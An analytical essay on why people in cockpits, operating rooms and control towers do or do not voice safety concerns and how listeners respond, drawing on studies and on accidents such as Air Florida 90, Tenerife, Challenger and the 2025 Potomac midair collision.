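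The reasons people gave for staying silent don't explain well how often they spoke up. Flight attendants mentioned punishment far more often than first officers did (81 per cent against 23), yet said they spoke up nearly twice as often. One explanation is that people gave reasons for a single silence they remembered, while the rates cover every occasion they could recall. Someone may fear punishment the few times they keep quiet and speak freely the rest of the time.

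These figures also depend on what each person counted as an occasion for speaking up. People can't report having kept quiet about a hazard they never noticed, and they leave out minor worries they have forgotten. The rates therefore can't show how many hazards go unmentioned. They also can't show whether speaking would have helped.

### What clinicians weigh

The cancer clinicians' most common reason for speaking up, by far, was to protect a patient. Some of their reasons for holding back also concerned other people. Twenty of the 32 said they held back mainly to avoid humiliating a colleague in front of patients or co-workers, and more than a third worried about damaging the patient's trust. Thirteen said they would avoid raising concerns with particular colleagues who were "difficult". Nearly half said it mattered whether they could predict the response, so they found it easier to correct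 a colleague of many years than a surgeon they met once a year.

The clinicians also judged how much harm was likely. A nurse said she would react at once if a colleague gave a patient the wrong infusion. But many let a missed hand disinfection pass, and one senior doctor thought that questioning the chief's authority in front of the patient would do more harm than the lapse. That may be right on a single occasion, but a small risk repeated over thousands of patients causes many infections. None of the clinicians mentioned protecting future patients as a reason to speak. When a mistake happened too fast to stop, they rarely raised it with the colleague afterwards.

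Surveys with hypothetical cases let researchers vary the mistake while asking everyone the same questions. *Silence That Can Be Dangerous* surveyed oncology staff this way. Depending on the case, between 45 and 96 per cent said they would speak up, and they were least likely to do so about hand disinfection. Potential harm strongly predicted their answers, but only slightly more than the discomfort they expected to feel. If people behave as they answered, staff may stay silent even when a patient is in greater danger, if objecting would be very awkward.

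Answers like these may flatter the people who give them. Schwappach and Gehring warn that a clinician who kept quiet may later justify the silence by deciding that the risk was low. The decision would then have caused the judgement of harm, instead of the reverse. Saying you would do something is also different from doing it. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* lists questionnaires that variously cover attitudes, intentions, workplace mood and past behaviour, so two surveys of "speaking up" may not have measured the same thing.

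### Psychological safety

Edmondson defines psychological safety as a shared belief that a workplace is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Team members who hold this belief expect that nobody will punish or ridicule them for asking a question, admitting a mistake or raising a concern. In the comparison, psychological safety lowers C, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what they hear.

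Psych Safety's *Speaking Up in the Operating Room*, a summary of Edmondson's 2003 study of surgical teams, gives the example of a nurse who dropped a freshly removed vein graft on the floor during an operation. The surgeon said nothing and went to take another one. Staff retold the story across the hospital, so one calm reaction influenced what many others expected. The summary distinguishes reacting calmly from giving staff a good reason to contribute. A surgeon might explain convincingly why everyone's observations matter and still punish people who offer them.

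*Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems* (2020) surveyed 1,490 crew members at one airline. Within the cockpit or cabin team, higher-status people felt safer, which partly explained why they spoke up more. Pursers also have to speak up to the pilots. Whether they did so was related to how safe they felt within their own cabin team, but not measurably to how safe they felt with the pilots. The researchers suggest that a supportive team can give people confidence outside it. However, a single survey can't establish whether feeling safe came before speaking up, and people may feel safer because they have spoken up without trouble.

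Studies of outcomes are also difficult to interpret. According to Queen's University's *When it comes to surgery, your doctor's leadership skills play a crucial role*, surgical teams that reported more psychological safety had more observed errors during operations but fewer severe complications after patients went home. The researchers attribute this to the teams pointing out and correcting small errors before they became serious. That is plausible if observers learned of errors partly from what the team said. If they spotted the errors independently, openness alone would not raise the count, and something else must explain the increase.

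Teams that feel safe can still avoid certain subjects. In *Exploring psychological safety in healthcare teams to inform the development of interventions*, staff described their teams as open and respectful, but some kept quiet about conflict because they didn't want to "rock the boat". One junior member expected more experienced colleagues to dismiss any confrontational point. A high psychological safety score is therefore weak evidence that people will challenge a senior colleague's decision.

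### An experiment with encouraging and discouraging surgeons

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a leader's words change what people do. Fifty-five medical students learned on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each then helped a senior surgeon remove a fallopian tube in a simulated keyhole operation. The researchers randomly assigned 28 students to hear encouraging remarks, such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard discouraging ones, such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time."

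The surgeon later told every student to cut without burning. The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students spoke up (82 per cent), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30 per cent).

The students were randomly assigned to the remarks they heard, so the remarks probably caused the gap. The groups were small, but the true difference is still likely between 30 and 75 percentage points. This is much better evidence than a survey, since the students had to act. But every student heard one of the two scripts, so the experiment can't show whether encouragement helped, discouragement hurt, or both. The discouraging surgeon also told students directly to save their questions, and some may simply have obeyed. And the students had just learned the correct sequence, which made them unusually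 sure of it.

No direct replication appears to have come out between 2024 and 2026. The anaesthesia residents struggled to object even in a flat hierarchy, which is a reason not to expect such a large effect everywhere.

A leader's politeness may not be enough to get people to speak up. Pack, Columbus and colleagues (2022), in *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, had obstetricians make five planned mistakes in front of midwives, nurses, residents and family doctors who didn't know about the plan. In one, the obstetrician requested a drug for a patient whose asthma made it unsafe. The researchers told the obstetricians to act as they might on a bad night, but not to bully anyone. Across 13 simulations, the teams often went along with the mistakes. The obstetricians had expected challenges, and one began to wonder whether the team was scared to disagree. The study had no comparison group, so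 it can't show how much the leaders' manner mattered, but it suggests that leaders are poor judges of how approachable they are.

### From command to hint

People can voice a doubt without objecting bluntly. Mitigated speech is the linguistic term for softening a warning into a suggestion, question or hint to avoid offending someone. The psychologists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu sorted pilots' requests into types, which can be arranged roughly from most to least direct. The examples here are invented for a plane low on fuel.

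| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn towards the airport now." |
| Shared obligation | "We need to turn towards the airport now." |
| Suggestion | "Let's turn towards the airport." |
| Question | "Do you want to turn towards the airport?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn back soon." |
| Hint | "That's about three thousand pounds left." |

Fischer and Orasanu gave pilots written descriptions of flights and asked what they would say to the other pilot. Captains favoured commands and first officers favoured hints. According to Psych Safety's *PS in Aviation (Special Edition)*, the difference in power had more effect on how people spoke than gender or culture did. In these terms, the flight engineer at Portland was hinting when he reported the fuel, and the first officer at Lubbock was asking a question when she wanted to go around.

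Softening a warning reduces the downside for the speaker but makes the warning easier for the listener to miss. In the nurse's example, a plain objection had an expected benefit of 15 and a downside of 20. Suppose a hint has a downside of only 4 but a 10 per cent chance of working. Its expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5, slightly more than its downside, so the nurse hints. This is better for the patient than silence, but the expected benefit is only a third of that from a plain objection.

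In the early 1980s Joseph Goguen and Charlotte Linde studied cockpit transcripts from accidents for NASA. They found that junior crew members softened their speech more than captains did, and that captains were less likely to take up softened suggestions. The wording may not have been the whole cause, because juniors presumably soften the suggestions they are least sure of, and captains may have good reasons to turn some of those down.

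Air Florida Flight 90 is the usual example of mitigated speech. On 13 January 1982 the Boeing 737 took off from Washington in heavy snow with ice on its wings. The crew had left the engine anti-ice system off, and ice blocked the probes that fed the main thrust gauges. The gauges therefore showed full take-off power when the engines were producing much less.

As the plane gathered speed, the first officer, who was flying, saw that something was wrong. He asked whether it seemed right, then said, "that's not right." The captain answered, "Yes it is, there's eighty," referring to the airspeed. The first officer disagreed again, then added, "maybe it is." The captain continued the take-off. The plane barely climbed before it hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people, four of them on the bridge.

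The NTSB blamed the captain in part for not stopping when the first officer drew his attention to the instruments. It also thought that a more assertive first officer might have prompted him to act. The first officer did say outright that something was wrong, but he didn't name the instrument or call for the captain to stop. His "maybe it is" could have been deference, or it could have been honest uncertainty, because the main thrust gauges did show the right figure. If he was unsure, it would have been more useful to say so and name the conflict, for example by saying that the thrust gauges looked normal but the other engine readings were too low.

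People sometimes have good reasons to be indirect. Many of the cancer clinicians used questions or gestures when a patient was listening, though colleagues didn't always understand these signals. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, senior doctors again made planned errors in a simulation. Team members often stepped back or asked something like "Do we have another option?" Some of the doctors later realised that a tired or overloaded leader could miss such cues. The researchers recommend teaching leaders to treat an odd question as a possible challenge and to ask what prompted it.

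### Elaine Bromiley

On 29 March 2005 Elaine Bromiley, a healthy 37-year-old, went into an English clinic for routine sinus surgery. After the anaesthetist put her to sleep, he couldn't get enough air into her lungs, and within minutes her blood oxygen was dangerously low. Another anaesthetist and the surgeon came to help, and the three consultants kept trying to pass a breathing tube through her mouth. Guidelines call for an emergency opening in the front of the neck when a patient can be neither intubated nor ventilated, but the doctors didn't make one. Her oxygen stayed very low for about 20 minutes, and she died 13 days later.

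Michael Harmer, a professor of anaesthetics, reviewed the case independently and found that nurses in the room had recognised how serious the situation was. One had equipment brought in for a tracheostomy, a surgical opening into the windpipe, and told the consultants it was available, but they didn't respond. Another arranged an intensive care bed, then cancelled it because the consultants looked at her as if she was overreacting. The patient's husband, Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot, has said that some of the nurses knew what needed to happen but didn't know how to broach the subject.

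The simple comparison doesn't explain this well. Even if speaking had only a 30 per cent chance of working, a nurse who was 80 per cent sure would expect a benefit of 0.8 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 240, far above any plausible embarrassment. The comparison leaves out whether the person knows how to speak effectively. The nurses acted and spoke, but what they told the consultants was that the equipment was available. The consultants, who were absorbed in another task, had to work out that someone thought they should use it immediately. A plainer version would have been, "We can't get oxygen into her. You need to open her neck now."

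## Doubts that are voiced and not acted on

The nurses in Elaine Bromiley's operating room told the consultants that the equipment was ready, and the consultants carried on. Cockpit recordings contain similar exchanges. Noort and colleagues searched their 172 accident transcripts for safety voice (saying aloud that one sees a hazard) and safety listening (how other people respond). In all but two of the accidents, someone in the flight crew had raised a hazard. They concluded that silence is not the central problem, and that training should do more to make warnings effective once people give them.

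### How the researchers coded the transcripts

The accidents took place between 1962 and 2018 and killed 11,001 people. Research assistants went through the conversation of captains, first officers and flight engineers turn by turn. They counted a turn as safety voice if the speaker pointed out a possible danger or expressed concern, and they left out routine checklist items. They then read the next three turns and scored the response:

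| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Immediate action | 2 |
| Verbal agreement | 1 |
| No response | 0 |
| Disagreement or another negative reply | −1 |

On average, speakers raised a hazard in about 14 per cent of the turns in a transcript. One of the two accidents without any warning was the bombing of Air India Flight 182, in which the crew had nothing to warn about.

A single remark about any hazard counted as a warning, which makes it less surprising that 170 of 172 accidents had one. Remarks counted even if they came too late. At Portland, the engines were already failing when the first officer said they couldn't reach any airport and the captain gave the order to declare an emergency, but the remark still counted as safety voice and the order as immediate action.

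The researchers contrast their result with earlier studies in which people voiced about 44 per cent of their concerns. But that figure is a share of concerns, while theirs is a share of accidents with at least one warning. If a crew had eight concerns and voiced each independently with a probability of 0.44, the chance that it voiced at least one would be 1 − 0.56⁸, or about 99 per cent. Crews could therefore have kept quiet about most of their concerns and still produced this result.

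The coding may contain errors. The researchers checked agreement between raters on only two transcripts, with 291 turns. The agreement score for safety voice was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They reported no score for listening. A typical transcript had about 100 turns, so even occasionally labelling other remarks as warnings could add a warning to a transcript that had none.

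### Poor listening and later warnings

Most responses were favourable, with an average score of 0.89, close to verbal agreement. Crews consistently listened well in 82 accidents and repeatedly listened poorly in another 33. Some crews listened well and still could not save the aircraft. On Scandinavian Airlines Flight 751, the first officer said several times that they needed to return to the airport. Nobody disagreed, but ice from the wings had already gone into the engines.

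Transcripts with poorer listening contained less safety voice. The relationship was statistically significant but explained only about 4 per cent of the variation between transcripts. The researchers think people who were ignored became less willing to speak again. That is plausible, but they compared averages for whole transcripts, which can't show whether the poor listening came first. A sudden emergency could also leave a crew too little time to say much or respond well. A better test would follow individual speakers and see whether those who got no response waited longer before their next warning.

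The researchers also report that juniors were listened to less well than captains, and that listening improved after about 1981, when airlines began to introduce CRM training. The statistics printed for both findings need checking. For juniors, the paper gives F(1,229) = 1.345 and p = 0.002, but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.25, which is no evidence of a difference. For the improvement in listening, it gives F(1,133) = 1.685 and p < 0.001, but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.20. Misprinted degrees of freedom could explain both discrepancies. The data are public, so repeating the analysis could settle the matter.

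Safety voice clearly fell, by about 0.7 percentage points a year. The researchers suggest that crews who are heard the first time don't need to repeat themselves. This is hard to reconcile with their other finding that better listening went with more safety voice. Changes in recording equipment could also explain the fall. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reports that recorders from the 1960s onwards typically kept the last 30 minutes of sound, while those from the early 2000s keep the last 120. Longer recordings may include more ordinary conversation, which would reduce the share of turns about hazards even if crews spoke up just as often.

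The trends are also weak evidence about CRM because airlines adopted it at different times, so 1981 is only a rough marker. Trials of the training are better evidence of its effects.

### Power distance and its critics

Power distance is the degree to which people accept inequalities of power as legitimate or unavoidable. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on it, originally using surveys of IBM employees. Some writers have used it to explain why some countries have more plane crashes, arguing that high power distance keeps first officers quiet and makes captains dismissive.

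Noort and colleagues found evidence only for the first of these effects. With a 50-point rise in a country's score, the odds that a junior's turn raised a hazard fell by about a third, while the odds for a captain's turn rose by about a third. The score was almost uncorrelated with how well others listened to juniors (−0.04). If these results are right, captains in high-scoring countries hear fewer warnings from their juniors but don't respond to them any worse.

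Brendan McSweeney and other critics of Hofstede object that a single national score hides large differences between people in the same country. The problem is greater here because the researchers didn't know the pilots' nationalities. They used the 2015 score of the country where the airline was registered, even for crashes in the 1960s. The researchers argue that such errors would make the effect look smaller than it is.

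Random errors usually have that effect, but high-scoring countries may also differ in ways that bias the result. For example, some transcripts were English translations, and a translator can easily lose a hint. The results for juniors and captains were also only just significant by the usual standard, with p-values of 0.034 and 0.036. They are tentative evidence that national norms affect who speaks, and an airline can't use them to predict how a particular first officer will behave.

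### What a collection of accidents leaves out

Because the collection leaves out flights on which a warning worked, it is easy to underestimate how much warnings help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews face 10,000 hazards and voice 90 per cent of them:

| | Hazards | Share ending in an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Not voiced | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

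A hazard that someone voices is a fifth as likely to end in an accident as one that nobody voices. But an investigator who sees only the 140 accidents will find a warning in 90 of them, or 64 per cent, and may think warnings are useless. If speaking up itself lowers the risk, voicing the 1,000 hazards that went unmentioned would prevent 40 of the 140 accidents.

The transcripts show that speaking up is not enough to prevent an accident, but they can't show that silence is a minor cause, because that depends on how often crews voice hazards on flights that land safely. *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021), which describes the collection, says that data from normal flights would help clarify how communication prevents accidents. Airlines keep recordings of those flights confidential.

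Pandolfo and colleagues partly filled this gap by comparing crashes with near misses. A third of their 45 incidents ended with no damage and no deaths. In one of these, a controller in Australia saw an airliner taking off from the wrong runway and told the crew to stop, which they did. But the researchers couldn't compare how crews talked among themselves in the two groups, because most of the crashes came from cockpit recorders, while the near misses came from radio recordings, which leave out conversation between pilots. They also had no ordinary flights for comparison.

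### Why listeners dismiss warnings

The flight transcripts suggest that ignoring a warning is not always deliberate. In the 45 incidents, listeners rarely dismissed a concern openly. More often they passed over it without considering it, and some may not have heard it. One pilot who seemed to ignore repeated warnings about restricted airspace was on a different radio frequency. Researchers have often assumed that people who ignore a warning don't want to hear it. *Safety listening in organizations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed earlier work and found 36 terms and definitions for responses to safety concerns, which typically described the listener's motives.

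Attention can narrow when a task is difficult. In 1993 the crew of Kalitta Flight 808, a cargo flight, were looking for a strobe light that would help them land at Guantanamo Bay. The flight engineer remarked that they weren't getting their airspeed back. The captain's next words were "Where's the strobe?" When the flight engineer and first officer later warned of a stall, the captain told them to back off. The plane stalled and crashed.

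Ambiguous wording can also hide the problem. In 2017 the crew of Air Canada Flight 759 lined up to land on a taxiway at San Francisco where four airliners were waiting. They told the controller that they saw lights on the runway and asked him to confirm that they could land. He said they could, and correctly told them that nobody else was on the runway, but he didn't explain the lights. A pilot on the ground then made the problem obvious by saying, "He's on the taxiway!", and the controller told the crew to go around.

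People may listen carefully to each other and still not question their plan. In 1968 a warning horn sounded as United Airlines Flight 9963 was taking off. The captain thought the trim was wrong, and the first officer correctly told him that it wasn't. They continued the take-off while trying to find the cause. The plane hit a drainage ditch and caught fire. The first officer had ruled out one cause, but stopping would have given them time to find out why the horn was sounding.

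The speaker's status probably matters too, though its effect is hard to separate from the effect of wording because juniors hint more. A captain can also reasonably expect an inexperienced colleague to be wrong, except when the colleague has noticed something the captain hasn't.

### Tenerife

On 27 March 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 collided with a Pan Am 747 on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain had begun his take-off without clearance while the Pan Am plane was still taxiing on the same runway. His crew had received instructions for their route after take-off, and the captain apparently took these as permission to leave. Radio interference then made it hard for the crew to hear messages that would have corrected him.

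The KLM crew could still hear the Pan Am crew say they would report when they were clear of the runway. The flight engineer asked, "Is he not clear then?" The captain asked what he had said, and the engineer repeated the question. The captain answered emphatically that the other plane was clear, and neither the engineer nor the first officer objected again. The planes collided less than 20 seconds after the engineer first asked.

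Several of the usual causes were present. The captain had already committed to the take-off, and he was one of KLM's most senior instructors. The engineer put his concern as a question, so the captain could answer it without explaining how he knew. But the engineer was rightly asking whether the runway was empty, and the captain couldn't see far enough through the fog to check. If the captain believed he had clearance, he probably also assumed the runway was empty. The question should have made him doubt that assumption, but he seems to have based his answer on it.

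This exchange also shows why researchers can't judge listening from one reply. Pandolfo and colleagues classify the captain's request for the engineer to repeat himself as questioning, which they count as engagement. The captain engaged long enough to hear the concern, but he continued the take-off without checking it.

### Challenger

Organisations can dismiss warnings even when they have hours or years to consider them, as they did before the 2025 midair collision near Washington. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. Temperatures were forecast to be much lower than at any earlier launch, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff to work. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then overruled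 their engineers and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

Engineers later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that they had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe. Where the burden of proof lies matters most when evidence is incomplete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the data leave a 20 per cent chance of a fatal failure. Two people could agree on that risk and still decide differently, because someone who requires proof of safety will delay the launch, while someone who requires proof of danger will go ahead.

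NASA had also become used to the problem. According to Pandolfo and colleagues, managers understood the engineers' concerns but waived them, as they had done before without consequences. Earlier successes were some evidence that the seals could survive damage, but poor evidence about a launch in much colder weather.

The engineers had trouble proving their case partly because the discussion focused on flights with damaged seals. Damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 launches at 66°F or above. Leaving safe flights out of the analysis can hide the value of speaking up in the same way.

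### When it is reasonable to reject a warning

Many warnings are wrong, and following a wrong one can be dangerous, so a listener who agrees with every warning is not necessarily listening well. In 2001 a controller in Japan told the wrong airliner to descend. Its crew obeyed, although their collision-avoidance equipment was signalling them to climb, and narrowly missed another plane.

*The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025), a method for coding conversations, separates declining a warning from dismissing it. People who decline a warning have considered it and judged that the concern is mistaken or the request is impossible. After birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, the controller offered the captain several runways. The captain replied that he could not reach them and landed on the Hudson River. On the scale that Noort and colleagues used, a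 disagreement like this scores −1, which is lower than the score for ignoring the controller.

A good rejection of a suggestion includes a reason that someone else can check. In 1992 the crew of a cargo plane that had lost engines over France considered landing at a military airfield. The captain said the runway was too short. The first officer asked the controller, who said it was 4,000 metres long. The captain accepted this, and they landed there safely. Because the captain had given his reason, the first officer could correct him within seconds.

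This distinction, which matters most here, is harder to make reliably across many incidents. Raters using the new tool agreed well overall, scoring between 0.80 and 0.87 on the measure that Noort and colleagues used. But declining and dismissing were both rare, and the raters differed noticeably in how often they recorded them, so the tool is least dependable on this distinction.

Hindsight may also affect which replies researchers count as dismissals. Pandolfo and colleagues found that they could often identify a dismissal only by looking at what happened afterwards. If two captains give the same brief refusal and only one crashes, researchers who know the outcomes may call the crash captain's reply a dismissal and the other's a considered decision.

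*Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a doctoral thesis covering 412 incidents, is the largest analysis so far. It reports that good listening restored a crew's understanding of the situation, which in turn made incidents less severe. If knowing the outcomes influenced how raters judged the listening, part of that relationship would come from the ratings themselves. Using raters who didn't know how each incident ended would provide a stronger test. Time could also explain part of the relationship, since emergencies that leave more of it may allow both better listening and safer endings.

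A listener has to respond to a warning before knowing whether it is right. In an invented example, five of every 100 warnings are right. Ignoring a correct warning causes a loss of 1,000 units, acting on any warning causes a loss of 20, and checking it first causes a loss of 1.

| Policy | Cost per 100 warnings |
|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 |
| Act on every warning | 100 × 20 = 2,000 |
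| Check each one and act if it is right | 100 × 1 + 5 × 20 = 200 |

Ignoring every warning gives the worst results, even though the person who does it is right 95 per cent of the time and often sees confirmation that colleagues worry too much. Checking gives a much lower total, even if it is less reliable than the table assumes. If checking missed one of the five correct warnings, the total would be 1,180, still well below the total for acting on everything.

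Sometimes there is no time to check, or the person who could check refuses to. In 1999 a United Airlines crew got lost in fog after landing at night and told the controller they might be on a runway. She told them to stop talking and cleared a US Airways flight to take off. The US Airways crew heard the exchange and refused to move until someone worked out where the United plane was. The controller insisted it was nowhere near the runway, but she let them wait. They didn't know whether she was right, and waiting delayed them by only a few minutes.

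## How a team loses its shared picture of the situation

The controller and the pilots in the 1999 incident disagreed openly about where the lost plane was. The US Airways crew therefore knew that somebody was wrong, so they waited. People are in more danger when they disagree without knowing it, because each acts sensibly on a different understanding of events and nobody sees a reason to object.

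### Situation awareness and shared mental models

In 1988 the human factors engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving (level 1), understanding (level 2) and projecting (level 3). At Portland, perceiving meant reading 5,000 pounds on the fuel gauge, understanding meant knowing that this was enough for 23 minutes of flight, and projecting meant foreseeing that the engines might stop before the cabin was ready.

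Endsley describes team situation awareness as the degree to which each member has the awareness their job requires. A controller has to follow every aircraft in the area, while a pilot mainly needs to know about the ones that could come close. Their pictures can differ, but they have to match on the facts that matter to both.

A shared mental model is the knowledge that team members share about the task, the equipment and who will do what. It lasts longer than awareness of a particular moment. The psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas developed the idea around 1990 to explain how good teams coordinate with very little talk. Members who understand the job in the same way can predict what the others will do next. If their understanding differs, they still make predictions, but some are wrong.

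A picture of a situation can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose two friends agree to meet at the station entrance, but the station has two entrances. Each waits at a different one and decides that the other is late. Neither can find the mistake from what he already knows, so they would have to compare details, which neither has a reason to do.

### The midair collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines Flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. This account follows the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) and the analysis its chair, Jennifer Homendy, gave to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

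The helicopter was flying south along the river's east bank on Route 4, a charted path with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The pilot at the controls was taking her annual test with night vision goggles, while an instructor monitored and handled the radio. Most planes that night were coming straight in from the south to runway 1, which put them on the helicopter's right.

The controller asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead, because he needed more space between arrivals so that waiting planes could take off. The captain told his first officer "I really don't want to" before accepting. To reach runway 33, the jet had to swing east and then turn left across Route 4, so it approached from the helicopter's left.

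The table shows what each party probably believed. Investigators could interview the controller, but they had to infer the crews' beliefs from recordings, flight data and tests.

| Time before impact | Controller | Helicopter crew | Jet crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min 20 s | The jet will circle to runway 33 | Cannot hear the jet's crew accept the change | They will circle to runway 33 |
| 1 min 57 s | The helicopter sees the jet and will avoid it | The jet is one of the distant lights ahead and poses no conflict | Nobody has told them about the helicopter |
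| 20 s | The two are too close, so he checks that the helicopter still sees the jet | The traffic is still heading for runway 1 | An automated voice warns of traffic, without saying where |
| 15 s | The helicopter will pass behind the jet | They have an aircraft in sight, and nothing has changed | They may have heard that the helicopter would pass behind them |
| 6 s | The problem is in hand, and another plane is about to call | The controller is worried that they are too far out over the river | They are lining up with the runway |
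| 1 s | Talking to the other plane | Unaware of the jet | They see the helicopter and pull up |

The first gap opened when radio interference kept the helicopter crew from receiving the word "circling". The controller had told them that a "CRJ", the jet's type, was just south of the Wilson Bridge and "circling" to runway 33. The NTSB thinks the word might have alerted the instructor to the jet's path. He did receive "runway three three", which already implied that the jet would cross Route 4, so "circling" would have been more of a reminder than a new fact. But he would have had to stop and work out the path from the runway number, and in the previous 47 seconds he had made a radio report, corrected the pilot's altitude, coached her on the pedals and a turn, and pointed out a crane.

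The instructor answered almost at once that he had the traffic in sight. Five planes were approaching, about 3, 7.5, 11, 15 and 20 miles away, and Flight 5342 was the second closest. McKenny (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that night vision goggles let pilots see planes more than 14 nautical miles away but make their distance and type hard to judge. Investigators who tried the goggles from a nearby roof struggled to tell which plane was closest to the bridge. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet and had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. Nobody can now establish where he was looking, but his quick reply and the fact that he never pointed the jet out to the pilot both support that conclusion.

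The crew were also higher than they thought. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, but the helicopter's pressure altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low. That error was the sum of smaller ones, each within its permitted tolerance. A helicopter at exactly 200 feet over the east bank would have had only about 75 feet between it and a jet landing on runway 33, so a permitted error could eliminate the gap. The helicopter also had a radio altimeter, and 15 seconds before impact the flight recorder logged its reading of 281 feet. But the Army trained its pilots to use the pressure altimeter to stay within route limits.

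Twenty-six seconds before impact, a conflict alert went off in the tower, where such alerts often sounded for aircraft in no danger. The controller asked the helicopter crew if they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it, but one of the pilots pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor replied that he had an aircraft in sight and asked again to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed.

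FAA rules instead called for a safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, a manoeuvre to make immediately. The NTSB found that a standard alert would have let either crew act in time to avoid the collision. The controller's question gave no indication of where to look. By then the jet was to the left of the instructor's 40-degree view through the goggles, and he had no reason to turn his head.

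The jet's crew could hear the controller's transmissions but not the helicopter's. They may therefore have heard the instruction that the helicopter crew missed and taken it as a sign that the helicopter would avoid them. The controller had meant to warn the jet's crew directly, but he put it off because he was busy and expected the jet to land before the helicopter reached its path. The jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic. Traffic." about 19 seconds before impact, but it was designed not to issue climb or descend instructions at that height. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on this kind of warning alone.

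Six seconds before impact, the instructor told the pilot, "alright kinda come left for me ma'am, I think that's why he's asking". This is mitigated speech, but the soft wording probably mattered less than what the instructor believed about the traffic. Moving left would have taken the helicopter away from planes landing on runway 1. The controller's question could have made him doubt his picture of the traffic, but he explained the question in a way that fitted that picture.

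### Three views of the same traffic

One controller was handling both the planes and the helicopters that night. The tower had combined the two jobs at 15:40, although its procedures said they should normally be separate until 21:30 on weekdays. Some controllers preferred the combined job because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague, and one said it helped him "build a bigger picture". Combining the jobs avoids losing information between two controllers, but it can leave one person with more aircraft than they can keep track of.

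The controller told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he was handling about ten aircraft. He considered asking for the jobs to be split, but a helicopter left the area and he decided he could manage. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was handling 12. According to Homendy, the tower's procedures and training documents gave no guidance on when or how a controller should ask for relief. Without it, controllers had to decide for themselves while busy with traffic.

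The supervisor could also have split the jobs, and he had enough staff in the building. He later said there had been no need because the tower was handling only one helicopter at a time. Radar and radio records show between three and five helicopters on the controller's frequency in the final 20 minutes. When investigators asked the staff to rate the complexity of the traffic from 1 to 5, the supervisor gave it a 2, the controller a 3 or 4, and the assistant controller a 4. The controller may have expected the supervisor to notice if he needed help, while the supervisor may have expected the controller to ask for it.

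The NTSB concluded that the supervisor was probably less alert than usual, partly because he had worked for more than four hours, including over two as supervisor. Simulator research supports this, since people became slower to detect complex conflicts after more than 90 minutes on a task. But nobody measured his alertness that night. The assistant could also have watched for the conflict, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing when it developed.

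### Earlier warnings about the route

The NTSB put the FAA's decisions first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed it and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The NTSB also blamed the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. It named errors by the helicopter crew and tower staff as causes too, but sent 33 of its 50 new recommendations to the FAA.

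After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB found no record of the requests or of a reply.

The group later proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office rejected the proposal because it used "hotspot" only for hazards on the ground. In March 2025, after the collision, the FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts.

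Data about the danger were also scattered. Radar records from January 2018 to February 2025 show 348 occasions when a helicopter on Route 1 or Route 4 and a plane came within 500 feet of each other, but the FAA had not used those records to track close encounters. A separate FAA tool flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the staff who reviewed them classified none as a near midair collision. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

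These numbers need the same caution as any evidence collected after an accident. Busy airports have many close encounters, and there was no standard for how many were too many. But the controllers had identified the right place in their proposal before the collision, so their proposal could be understood without hindsight.

### Expectation

People look for what they expect to see. In the year before the accident, only 5 to 7 per cent of planes landing northbound at the airport used runway 33, and some Army pilots had never encountered a plane landing there while flying Route 4. The instructor therefore had good reason to expect traffic on his right, and that expectation gave him little reason to check his left, where the plane was.

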